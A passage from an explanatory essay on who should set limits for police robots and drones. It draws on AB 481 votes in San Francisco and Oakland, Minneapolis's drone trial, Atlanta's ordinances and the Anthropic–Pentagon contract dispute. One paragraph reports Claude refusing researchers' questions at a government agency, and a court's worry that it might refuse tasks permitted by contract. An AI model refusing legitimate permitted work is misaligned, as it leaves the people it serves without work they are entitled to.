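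This arrangement has two weaknesses in policing. Reading and ticking off several rules could use up the thirty seconds. And if the superior gave the unlawful order, the only other person who can stop it is a subordinate. A department could instead give the second code to a control-room officer who doesn't answer to the commander, and choose that officer by rota so nobody can arrange for a friend to be on duty.

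A judge is more independent and knows the law better. Some American judges have approved warrants by email in under 15 minutes, which is fast enough for the journalist's flat but too slow for the woman who has thirty seconds. Judges also depend on what police tell them. In 2022 a former Louisville detective pleaded guilty to conspiring to falsify the application for a warrant to search Breonna Taylor's home. Police killed Taylor during the raid.

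An inspector can see patterns that a judge deciding one case can't, such as a commander who overrules 40 refusals in a year when others overrule three. But keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, for three or four refusals a day. Having inspectors review each decision the next morning would be cheaper. If inspectors could only review decisions, a corrupt one couldn't order an abuse, though they could still hide one.

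The best choice therefore depends on what the robot has refused to do. When there is time, as with the journalist's flat, only a judge should be able to overrule it. In an emergency, the commander and the control-room officer could together send the robot through a door, and the inspector would get the recording automatically. A commander who invented an emergency to search the journalist's flat would need the control-room officer's agreement, and the inspector could discover the lie because the recording would contain no screams.

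The rule should be stricter for the use of force. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wise to give no one the power to overrule a robot's refusal to fire, so that the robot could err only by not firing. This makes sense for police robots too, as long as officers are close enough to use lawful force themselves. If only the robot can reach an attacker, a mistaken refusal could lead to a death.

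## Who should set the limits, and by what procedure

In the United States, police departments often decide for themselves who can overrule a robot, where it may patrol and whether it may carry a weapon. Isaacs and colleagues call the existing regulation "anemic". City councils, state legislatures, Congress and manufacturers could each take over some of these decisions.

### Police chiefs and city councils

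The best argument for letting police chiefs set the limits is that they understand the work. During the Dallas standoff, no councillor could have compared the plans for stopping Micah Johnson. A chief can also correct a bad rule within a day, and may lose their job if a robot injures someone.

The weakness is that chiefs would be setting limits on their own departments. A chief can tighten or loosen a rule in a day, and residents may never hear about the change. Internal policies are also hard to enforce. If a robot films someone when a policy forbids it, that person usually can't sue over the violation alone. The Policing Project therefore wants the law to give people a right to sue, or to create an independent body that can remedy violations.

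City councillors answer to the people the robots will film and follow. They can hold a hearing in the affected neighbourhood, and they control much of the money. But they depend on the police and the vendor for most of what they know about a machine, and a contract that bundles purchases can prevent them from voting on the machine alone. Durham's Axon contract combined drones with other things, so a councillor who wanted everything except the drones would have had to reject or renegotiate the package. A council's rules also bind only its own police, so a county sheriff or the state police can usually fly drones over the city without the council's permission.

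### State legislatures

A state law can bind every sheriff and small-town department, including those whose councils would never take up the subject. If it sets only a minimum, cities can still adopt stricter rules.

The minimum may be low, because police lobby state legislators too. In 2015 Rick Becker, a North Dakota legislator, introduced a bill to ban all weapons on police drones. A police lobby group got the ban narrowed to lethal weapons, which left police free to fit drones with Tasers or tear gas.

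States can also stop cities from restricting police more than state law does. Memphis officers beat Tyre Nichols to death after a traffic stop in 2023, and the city then barred police from stopping drivers for minor faults such as a broken tail light. Tennessee's legislature overrode the ordinance the next year. A cautious city should therefore want any state law on robots to expressly protect stricter local rules.

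### Joh's case for national rules

In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh argued for uniform national policies, with body cameras as her main evidence. Only a handful of American departments used the cameras before an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. The next year the Justice Department offered departments more than $20 million to buy them. Departments adopted them eagerly, many without detailed rules on when to record or who could see the video. Seattle put all the footage from its pilot program on YouTube, while other departments released nothing without a court order. Joh expected robots to spread in the same way, with more serious consequences because robots might be able to use force.

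She suggested a federal robotics commission that would build expertise and advise lawmakers at every level. She also wanted the federal government to attach conditions to its grants, since it can't order local police to adopt a policy. For example, it could refuse to pay for a robot able to use deadly force unless the department already had specific guidelines.

Conditions on federal grants for robots would apply only to departments that want the money. Miami-Dade got its self-driving patrol car free from a nonprofit, so such a condition would not have covered it.

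National rules can also be unstable, because one election can loosen them for every department in the country. President Obama restricted the transfer of some military equipment to police in 2015. President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017, President Biden brought some back in 2022, and Trump cancelled Biden's order in 2025.

The variety that worried Joh has a benefit, because when departments try different rules, researchers can compare the results. They couldn't have done this with camera policies if the federal government had imposed a single untested one in 2014. But researchers need comparable records, and departments left alone won't keep them. The best use for a robotics commission may be to specify what every department must report about its robots and publish the figures, while cities decide whether to have the robots at all.

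### Pledges, ethics boards and off switches

Manufacturers can set limits before any legislature does, and each manufacturer's decision applies to all its customers. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including Agility Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree, published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their robots or help others do so, to review customers' plans where possible, and to look for technical features that would make the robots harder to arm.

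The pledge carries no penalty, and nobody inspects the signatories. Ghost Robotics, the maker of the armed robot dog, did not sign. The companies also wrote that they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, so the letter did not oppose armed police machines in general. The pledge also did not stop someone from mounting a rifle on a robot dog that looked like a Unitree model, which Chinese state television showed on exercise with soldiers in 2024.

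Axon, which makes the Taser, set up an outside ethics board. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop such attacks. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

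The board's vote had not restrained the company, but the public resignations apparently did, though only for a time. In 2023, Isaacs and two colleagues wrote that Axon had made clear the idea was "still on the table". One of the three, Barry Friedman, had chaired the board and was among those who resigned. A promise about Tasers also doesn't stop a company from selling other products that hurt people. The three wrote that Axon acquired a company whose drones can carry a "sound distraction system" that fires five blasts at 165 decibels. A handgun shot measures about 140, so each blast has roughly 300 times the sound intensity.

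A stronger form of manufacturer control is a remote off switch. The Policing Project wants the law to require vendors to be able to disable a robot, or one of its features, if an agency uses it in a way that breaks the law or the vendor's terms of service. This could stop an abuse faster than a lawsuit. But vendors write their own terms of service, and a vendor could use the switch to win a dispute over an unpaid bill. Hackers could also attack the switch, and shutting down a robot halfway through a rescue could kill someone. A safer version would let the vendor act only on an order from a court or regulator, and only for breaches of the law.

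### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest test of a supplier's power to limit how a government uses its products comes from the military. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for the Department of War always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

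In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, gave different reasons for limiting AI's use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance. He wrote that such weapons might one day prove vital to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to power them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up. He also accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors.

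Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February 2026, but said the department had other vendors, and they would never hold a veto over it. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

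Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though the department remained free to pick another supplier. Lin also found that the limits in dispute were "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

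On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, while the appeals judges read theirs as requiring none. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. The majority still thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

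Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This seems to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control that Lin had treated as minor because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

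On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

The majority's reasoning could also affect robots that refuse unlawful orders. If a buyer can treat a built-in restriction as a sign of unreliability, a company that builds refusals into a police robot may lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't. A law requiring the same refusals in every police robot would remove that disadvantage.

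Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reports that Anthropic's usage policy has already frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration police, because it bans uses such as tracking someone's location without consent. OpenAI, which took a Pentagon contract after Anthropic's refusal, accepted looser terms. Those terms, reproduced in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, prohibit domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" the existing law on using soldiers as police "and other applicable law", so this prohibition adds little to the law itself. A later clause bars deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons or nationals", a phrase that leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country temporarily.

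### Whether a company's refusal helps democracy

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Lawfare quotes him as saying that Congress writes the laws and that the department would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed." Others want tighter limits on government but dislike having a company set them. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* describes contract limits as "undemocratic in origin, brittle in practice". A new chief executive or a bad financial year could end them.

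Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* argues that AI labs' own limits are essential as long as no effective law or oversight exists. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) objects to the Pentagon and Anthropic settling the matter by "ad hoc haggling".

Michael's argument would be stronger if Congress had debated autonomous weapons and voted to allow them. Where legislators haven't considered a practice, a supplier that declines to take part isn't overruling them. It is also odd to worry only about refusals, because a company that ships an armed robot to a police department makes policy too, and voters haven't approved that decision any more than they approved Anthropic's terms.

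The effect of a supplier's refusal depends on whether the public has other options. Suppose a council votes, after proper hearings, to let drones follow fleeing suspects, and one manufacturer refuses to sell drones for this use. If three others will sell them, the city may pay more, and residents learn that an expert supplier had doubts. If no other company has a suitable drone, the refusal overrides the council's decision. The same happens if a company sells the drones and then changes its terms after the city has come to rely on them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, fairly objects that this creates uncertainty for buyers. A supplier can address this objection by publishing its limits before the sale and giving long notice of any change.

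### The authorisation principle

*Democratic Policing* (2015), by the American law professors Barry Friedman and Maria Ponomarenko, makes the main argument for putting elected bodies first. Most government agencies need a statute before they can act, and usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Police generally work under broad laws that require them to enforce the criminal code but let them choose the methods. Courts review those methods only after police have used them, one case at a time, and rule on whether they are constitutional rather than whether the public wants them.

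Friedman and Ponomarenko would govern police practices through legislation and public rule-making. A department can now send out a patrol robot unless somebody stops it. Under the authorisation principle, it could not do so until a legislature had approved the robot's use or the department had adopted a rule after hearing the public. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) similarly proposes that the federal government be required to get approval from Congress before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

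The principle needn't cover every machine. A bomb-disposal robot threatens nobody's rights when it removes a suitcase, but Dallas police turned one into a weapon by loading it with explosives. Legislators therefore have to authorise functions rather than models of robot. The Policing Project, which Friedman founded, takes this approach, calling for regulation that names each permitted use and forbids police to reuse data for unauthorised purposes.

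A majority can still authorise something oppressive, especially if it expects other people to bear the burden. Joh feared that if police sent most of their patrol robots to poor minority neighbourhoods, it could feel like "an occupation" there. Voters in other neighbourhoods might be content with this. The Policing Project would require police to announce in advance where patrol robots will go and why, unless they document a reason for secrecy. Requiring robots to patrol rich and poor districts alike would be a stronger protection, because voters would be deciding about their own streets, but it would also waste some patrols on places with little crime.

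Legislators can also authorise a practice so vaguely that police in effect set the limits. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Germany's Constitutional Court went further in 2023, holding that two states' laws on police data-analysis software were unconstitutional because they did not limit closely enough when police could use it.

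### Hearings, ballots, boards and lotteries

A legislature that accepts the principle still has to find out what people think, and the usual ways of doing so differ greatly in who takes part.

| Procedure | Who takes part | How long they spend on it | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing and vote | Anyone who turns up | Often two or three minutes each | The elected members |
| Ballot measure | Everyone who votes | As long as each voter likes | The voters |
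| Standing citizen board | Appointed residents | Years | Usually the police chief or council |
| Expert task force | Appointed specialists | Months | Usually whoever appointed it |
| Citizens' panel | Residents chosen by lottery | Several days, often spread over months | Usually a council or legislature |

Hearings with a vote make it clearest who is responsible, since residents can vote out a councillor who ignores them. But the people who speak may not be typical of residents. Katherine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick (2019) studied housing meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, and found that speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male and homeowners, and that most opposed new building. A hearing on police robots might attract different people, perhaps activists and off-duty officers, but there's no reason to expect them to be typical either.

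Ballot measures let far more people take part in the decision, but they reduce a complicated policy to yes or no. In 2024, San Francisco voters had to accept or reject drones, cameras and looser rules on car chases together. Teenagers and immigrants without citizenship, who may deal with the police often, cannot vote.

A third option is to let residents help decide the police budget, including money for new technology. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) describes this as participatory budgeting. It makes people compare a robot with other things the same money could buy, such as street lights, but it doesn't help much when the robot is a gift.

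Standing boards can learn a subject in depth and check later whether police kept their promises. West Midlands Police in England has had an ethics committee since 2019 that examines its data projects and publishes its advice, but the chief constable makes the final decision. An expert task force knows more about sensors and software, but its members may present a choice about values as a technical finding. The body that appointed them can also disregard their vote, as Axon did with its board.

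Citizens' panels are meant to give ordinary people time to study an issue. Organisers typically write to thousands of households, then draw lots among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. A simple lottery isn't enough when a small group bears most of the burden. If 4% of a city's residents belong to the group that police stop most often, a panel of 50 drawn this way will contain two of them on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. Organisers can reserve more places for such a group, but the panel will then no longer mirror the city.

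The value of a panel lies in the reasons its members give and in any agreement among people who started out divided. Its vote should not be read as an opinion poll, because random variation alone could account for a 27 to 23 majority among 50 people.

### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, tried this method on a closely related technology. In 2020, its Citizens' Biometrics Council brought together 50 members of the public to consider which uses are acceptable for biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their faces, voices or other bodily features. The members heard from police, developers, regulators, academics and campaigners, and discussed the evidence in small groups. The organisers also held separate workshops with people from marginalised groups, which partly deals with the problem of small numbers.

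The members made 30 recommendations, published in 2021. They wanted more comprehensive legislation, an independent body with real authority to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its design and use, but did not call for a general ban. Ordinary people who had spent months on the subject could agree on conditions for its use, including by police.

Their influence on the law is less clear. The British government did not open a consultation on a new legal framework for police facial recognition until December 2025, more than four years later. The recommendations are also limited to biometrics, so they apply to a patrol robot that scans faces but don't address whether it should carry a Taser.

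A panel can have more effect if its recommendations lead to a vote, as happened in Ireland. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 people, chosen to reflect the population, recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. Parliament then called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. A city could take a similar approach to robots by requiring its council to vote publicly on each of a panel's recommendations within, say, three months.

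### What a public can settle in advance

Many of the important choices require no engineering knowledge. Residents can decide whether robots may use force, enter homes, attend protests or identify passers-by, how long police may keep the recordings, and who may overrule a refusal. The Policing Project suggests first asking what problem a technology is supposed to solve and whether something less costly would solve it. For example, a department that wants a robot to deter car thieves should have to explain why better lighting would not be enough.

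Specialists should make other choices, such as how quickly a 300-pound robot should brake when a toddler runs in front of it. These choices don't need public debate, provided someone competent makes them and someone else checks them. The Policing Project recommends that a government agency or private standards body set minimum safety requirements for robots that work near people, with independent testing. It would also require vendors to support any advertising claim with data.

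Some settings that look technical depend on value judgments. Suppose a robot's gun detector can run in two modes. The sensitive mode detects 95% of people holding guns and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The cautious mode detects 80% and wrongly flags 0.2%. If the robot scans 10,000 people, ten of whom are holding guns, the sensitive mode finds one or two more armed people but also flags about 180 more unarmed people. Engineers can supply these numbers, but they have no special knowledge of whether finding one or two more armed people justifies 180 more false alarms. The answer may depend on whether an alarm leads to a second look or to officers arriving with guns drawn. A council could set the limit on false alarms, and engineers could then find the setting that detects the most guns within it.

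Software updates raise a similar problem. A council may approve a patrol robot in January and discover in June that new software lets it recognise faces. Requiring a vote on every update would leave security holes open for months. The council could instead let the department install fixes at once, but require a new vote for any update that adds a function, collects a new kind of data or reduces human control. An outside technician, not the vendor, should decide whether an update needs a vote.

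No legislature can foresee every emergency, so police will sometimes have a good reason to use a robot in a way that nobody has authorised. Lawmakers can still decide beforehand how much discretion police will have in these cases. For example, they could let a chief approve an unlisted, unarmed use when someone's life is in danger, provided the chief explains the decision publicly within 30 days. They could also make every approval expire after two years, so that police would have to submit their records and apply again.

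## What happened when elected bodies and voters decided

Officials in several American cities have voted on police robots, which provides some evidence of how the authorisation principle works in practice. Since 2022, California law has required local police to ask elected officials for permission.

### What California's approval law requires

California's Assembly Bill 481, passed in 2021, requires police to get approval before they buy or borrow "military equipment", apply for money to pay for it, or accept it as a gift. The list in the State of California's *Government Code Section 7070* includes remotely piloted ground vehicles and aircraft, weaponised vehicles of any kind, tear gas and flashbang grenades. Police also need approval to use equipment they already own in a new way, so a department with permission to use a robot for bomb disposal would need further approval to use it to attack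 someone with explosives.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Police write a policy that lists each type of equipment, its cost, its permitted uses, the training officers need and how people can complain.
2. They post the policy online at least 30 days before a public hearing.
3. The body that oversees them, usually a city council or county board, discusses the policy at an open meeting and hears comments.
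4. That body may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, that the policy protects people's rights and welfare, that any purchase is cost-effective, and that police have followed earlier policies or corrected their breaches.
5. Every year, police report on uses, complaints, violations and costs, and hold a public meeting. The council or board then votes on whether to renew its approval.

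Police had to start this process by May 1, 2022 for equipment they already owned. If a council did not approve a policy within 180 days of receiving it, police had to stop using the equipment. A council could therefore end the equipment's use by not acting, whereas in most American cities police can keep using equipment unless the council acts.

The law covers county sheriffs and expressly lets cities add stricter rules. State police are largely exempt. The California Attorney General's *Guidance re* (2024) explains that state agencies must write policies but don't need a governing body's approval. The law sets no fine for a department that ignores it.

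The law also covers unmanned vehicles only if they are "remotely piloted", a gap that matters more as robots improve. A department with an unarmed K5 that patrols by itself, or a self-driving car like Miami-Dade's, could argue that it needs no approval, even though it would need approval if an officer steered the same machine. Councils can close this gap by adding self-driving machines to the list of covered equipment.

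### San Francisco's two votes

San Francisco's police had a dozen working robots when AB 481 took effect. They had bought the robots between 2010 and 2017, mostly for bomb calls, and had never used one to deliver an explosive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill*. The department had no rule on using robots for force and had to write one because of the law.

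The first draft did not say how police could use the robots. Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence forbidding police from using robots to apply force to any person, and police crossed it out, according to the local news site Mission Local. Their replacement, as quoted by FindLaw, allowed deadly force when the risk of death is imminent and "outweighs any other force options available". That clause is badly drafted, since a risk can't outweigh an option, but police presumably meant that no other kind of force would be enough.

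Symon (2022) quotes another sentence of the draft, which limited the robots to a list of situations. The list included criminal apprehensions, which make up a large part of police work.

In its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the San Francisco Police Department said it had no plans to put guns on robots. In extreme circumstances, a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building and incapacitate or disorient someone who was endangering lives. The department classed the charge as "intermediate" force, moving it to a higher category if someone was seriously injured or killed, which officers can't know before they detonate it.

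The supervisors debated the policy for more than two hours on November 29, 2022. Supporters said the police needed the option in case of a mass shooting. Rafael Mandelman, who voted for it, was troubled by colleagues who described the police as untrustworthy and dangerous. Shamann Walton, the board's president, replied that he was "pro-people of color" and not anti-police, and that the board kept being asked to approve more weapons. The city's public defenders wanted Peskin's sentence restored to the policy.

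The board added two conditions before passing the policy 8 to 3. Officers would first have to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not subdue the suspect, and one of three senior commanders would have to authorise the use of the robot. The first condition did little to restrain officers, because they could meet it by concluding that the alternatives would fail, without trying them.

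One supervisor in the majority, Connie Chan, told the board that "according to state law, we are required to approve the use of these equipments." If Chan meant that the board had to say yes, she was mistaken. AB 481 requires police to seek approval, and it forbids a council from granting it unless the policy passes all the tests in the fourth step.

San Francisco's board must vote twice to pass a city law, so opponents had a week to organise. News outlets around the world covered the story. More than 50 local organisations signed a letter of protest, and the three dissenting supervisors joined dozens of demonstrators outside City Hall. On December 6 the board reversed itself and banned deadly force by robot. It kept the uses nobody objected to, such as inspecting dangerous places, and sent the question of deadly force back to a committee.

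Accounts of the second vote differ. The digital-rights group EFF reported that the ban passed 8 to 3 and named five supervisors who had switched sides, including Peskin and Chan. The Associated Press called the vote unanimous in *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), published by Fortune. Perhaps the board split over adding the ban and then united behind the amended policy. There appears to have been no later vote to allow deadly robots.

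Some officials complained that nothing substantive had changed in the week between the votes. They had a point, because no new evidence about robots had emerged, but more people now knew about the policy. Some supervisors felt that the public had been given too little time before the first vote, according to NPR's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). Campaigners had been lobbying against the policy for months, but few other people paid attention until the board approved it.

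AB 481 still made a difference. Before it, no city rule stopped San Francisco's police from using a robot to kill someone, as Dallas police had, and no supervisor had to take a position on whether they should. The law also nearly gave police a mandate they had never had. After the first vote, Chief William Scott described the result as a sign of San Franciscans' confidence in the department. That mandate would have stood if the city required only one vote to pass a law.

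Oakland police wanted to be able to arm robots with shotguns. They dropped the idea after public opposition, before the council voted, and chose pepper spray instead. By December 2022, San Francisco and Oakland were the only cities that had discussed lethal robots under AB 481, and neither ended up allowing them. But a robot armed with pepper spray can still hurt people, and the ACLU's proposed ban would forbid it.

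Under the same law, the Los Angeles City Council voted 8 to 4 in May 2023 to accept an unarmed robot dog, worth about $278,000, from a private police foundation. As a condition, the council required police to report every three months on how they used it. In a city without an approval law, police might have accepted the gift without a vote.

### San Francisco's voters loosen the rules

In March 2024, fifteen months after the reversal, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which gave police more freedom to use technology. Mayor London Breed had put the measure on the ballot, and about 54% voted for it.

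A 2019 city law had required police to get the supervisors' approval before using a new surveillance technology. Proposition E lets police start using one immediately, submit a policy within a year, and keep using it unless the supervisors reject the policy. The measure also lets police use drones during car chases and pursue suspects for more kinds of crime.

If police wanted to try software that recognises people by the way they walk, the 2019 law required six of the 11 supervisors to approve it before the first test. Under Proposition E, police could use the software for a year before the supervisors saw a policy, and stopping it would then take six votes. A 5–5 tie, with one member absent, would have blocked the software under the 2019 law but would leave it in use under Proposition E.

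The voters could not remove every check on drones, because AB 481, a state law, overrides inconsistent city rules. Police still need the supervisors' approval for remotely piloted aircraft. The law protected the elected board's power against the city's own voters, which shows that more direct democracy does not always mean tighter control.

The result shows that the activists of December 2022 did not represent the whole city's views on police technology in general. It doesn't show that San Franciscans had changed their minds about armed robots, which Proposition E didn't cover, or how many voters wanted drones, since the measure bundled them with looser rules on car chases.

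### A tied vote in Minneapolis

In July 2026 the Minneapolis City Council considered much milder machines, drones that would fly to emergency calls from a fire station on the city's north side. The drone maker Skydio had offered the police a free 75-day trial. Police hoped to arrive sooner and to clear some calls without sending an officer. The median response time in the area's precinct was 7 minutes 48 seconds, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes down drone pilot program for police department* (2026).

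The council had to approve the contract even though it cost nothing. Residents filled City Hall and an overflow room, and the city received 165 pages of written comments, most of them hostile. sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026) describes three main objections:

- Skydio had supplied the Israeli military and the American immigration police.
- Residents distrusted a police department that was still under a reform agreement after an officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. They expected it to turn an emergency tool into constant surveillance of Black and minority neighbourhoods.
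- During a federal operation called Metro Surge, drones had flown low over neighbourhoods at night, and some people had felt they were living under occupation.

A minority of the comments supported the drones. These commenters complained of rising crime, illegal dumping and workshops that dismantled stolen cars, and said police usually came too late to catch anyone. LaTrisha Vetaw, the trial's main sponsor on the council, represents part of the north side. Mayor Jacob Frey also backed the trial, saying residents should not become "collateral damage because of geopolitics".

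The contract failed on July 16 when the council split 6 to 6, short of the required majority. Jamal Osman, who had previously supported the trial, cast the deciding sixth vote against the contract. He was open to new technology but wanted a vendor that didn't work with "militaries that are killing other people". Because he objected to the manufacturer, the vote didn't settle whether drones should answer emergency calls, and the council might approve the same flights if police propose a different supplier.

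Todd Barnette, Minneapolis's community safety commissioner, complained that the city had lost a chance to base its policy on local evidence. His complaint is fair about response times, which the city could have measured over 75 days of flights. But opponents were mainly worried about what police would do with the drones after a few years, and no one could have learned that from such a short trial. Minneapolis can also learn from St. Paul and Minnetonka, which already use these kinds of drones.

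San Francisco's supervisors at first approved a robot that could carry a bomb to a suspect, while Minneapolis refused a borrowed camera drone. The danger of the machines can't explain this difference, but the timing of the opposition also differed. In Minneapolis, objectors packed the building before the council's only vote, while in San Francisco most objectors arrived after the first of two votes.

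### Atlanta bans a robot its police don't have

Atlanta's council took up the issue of armed robots before the city's police had asked for any. In early October 2026, council member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced the Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act, or H.A.L.T. Act. According to *‘Robots with guns’* (Abusaid, 2026), Bakhtiari got the idea from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement of a military command for autonomous warfare, and expected the technology to spread to local police.

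The act went to two committees the following week. *Atlanta City Council halts ‘robots with guns,’ endorses Starbucks boycott* (Ritchie, 2026) reported that the council had halted the robots at a heated session on October 19, and described the act as prohibiting armed robots in the city.

Press accounts differ on how much the proposal would prohibit. Abusaid described a ban on acquiring AI tools that could use lethal force without human oversight. WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026) described a broader ban on buying or accepting weaponised AI systems and autonomous weapons, and reported Bakhtiari's view that the ban would cover drones with Tasers.

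| Machine | If the ban covers only lethal force without human oversight | If the ban covers all weaponised AI |
|---|---|---|
| A new drone that chooses whom to shoot | Banned | Banned |
| A new drone with a Taser that fires by itself | Probably allowed, unless a Taser counts as lethal | Banned |
| A new drone with a Taser and AI navigation, fired by an officer | Allowed | Probably banned |
| A bomb-disposal robot the police already own, loaded with explosives and steered by an officer | Allowed | Probably allowed, since it has no AI and the city isn't acquiring it |

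The last row describes what Dallas police did in 2016, the only well-known case of American police killing someone with a robot. On either account, a ban on acquiring autonomous weapons would not stop Atlanta's police from doing the same.

The act is also weak evidence that councils can restrain police. Atlanta's police had no such weapons, and no plan to buy them was under consideration, so the council did not have to refuse a request or take anything away.

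### Atlanta's slower argument about surveillance

Atlanta has moved much more slowly on rules for the technology its police use every day. In September 2026 Mayor Andre Dickens proposed an ordinance on surveillance tools. Under the existing process, the city decides how closely to review a purchase largely by its cost, so a free trial or a donated robot may get little scrutiny. Under the ordinance, the city would also consider what the technology can do, and the rules would cover trials, gifts and no-cost agreements, according to CBS News' *Atlanta mayor proposes new rules for Flock cameras*. Police could still use a tool temporarily in an emergency or at a major event.

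The ordinance sorts technology into three tiers, which FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology* sets out:

| Tier | Example | What the city would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-impact technology | No review |
| 2 | Automated number-plate readers | An impact report, a use policy, and review by a panel that hears public comment |
| 3 | Facial recognition | Everything in Tier 2, and a vote of the full council before use |

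The seven-member panel could recommend limits but not impose them. A patrol robot's tier would presumably depend on its sensors. One that read number plates would go to the panel, and one that recognised faces would need a council vote. A robot with a Taser and an ordinary camera might fall into a low tier, because the ordinance covers only surveillance. The H.A.L.T. Act would then be the only city rule dealing with its weapon.

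The council discussed the ordinance on November 18 but did not vote. A separate ordinance on plate readers and police cameras had already gone back to committee in September with no date for another vote, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta sends Flock camera safeguards back to committee*. Bakhtiari complained that the city had gone six years without regulating the technology. CBS News counted more than 45 Georgia officers and officials who had been fired, had resigned or had come under investigation since July over alleged misuse of plate readers.

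The delay has an obvious cause. Police Chief Darin Schierbaum told the council that plate readers had contributed to more than 62% of the year's homicide arrests. The figure doesn't show how many of those arrests police would have made without the readers, but any council member who votes for limits can expect opponents to cite it after the next murder. Supporters of armed robots have no comparable figure to cite.

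Pflugerville, Texas, acted faster. In October 2026 its council unanimously passed an ordinance called the SAFE Act after cancelling a contract for license plate readers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*. A commission of residents will review proposed technology, and high-risk products will need the council's approval. The ordinance also allows AI to assist city employees but not to replace human judgment in significant decisions, including those about law enforcement. A patrol robot could therefore report a trespasser, but an officer would have to decide how to respond. Like most such rules, the ordinance doesn't specify how carefully the officer must consider that decision.

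### Robots that arrived without a vote

New York's police have acquired and given up robots without the City Council ever approving one. In 2020 they leased a robot dog from Boston Dynamics. When officers took it into a public housing building in 2021, residents and politicians objected. Council member Ben Kallos complained that police were replacing officers on the beat with robots. The department ended the lease.

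The outcry kept robot dogs out of the police department for two years. In April 2023 a new mayor, Eric Adams, announced that the police would get two of them for about $750,000. The department paid with forfeiture money, which comes from cash and property that authorities seize in criminal cases. Council members, who argue over the police budget every year, didn't get to vote on this purchase.

New York's surveillance technology law, the POST Act of 2020, requires police to publish a policy and accept comments, but the council can't use it to block a machine. The department covered the robot dogs and the K5 by adding to its existing policy on cameras, which meant treating a robot that moves through a crowded station as a new kind of camera. The K5 left the Times Square station in early 2024, after its trial, also without a vote by any elected body.

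Other police forces have got robots in ways that voters were unlikely to notice. Honolulu's police spent about $150,000 of federal pandemic relief on a robot dog, which they used to take the temperatures of homeless people at a city camp. The Massachusetts State Police borrowed one from Boston Dynamics for three months in 2019, and the public found out when the ACLU requested the records.

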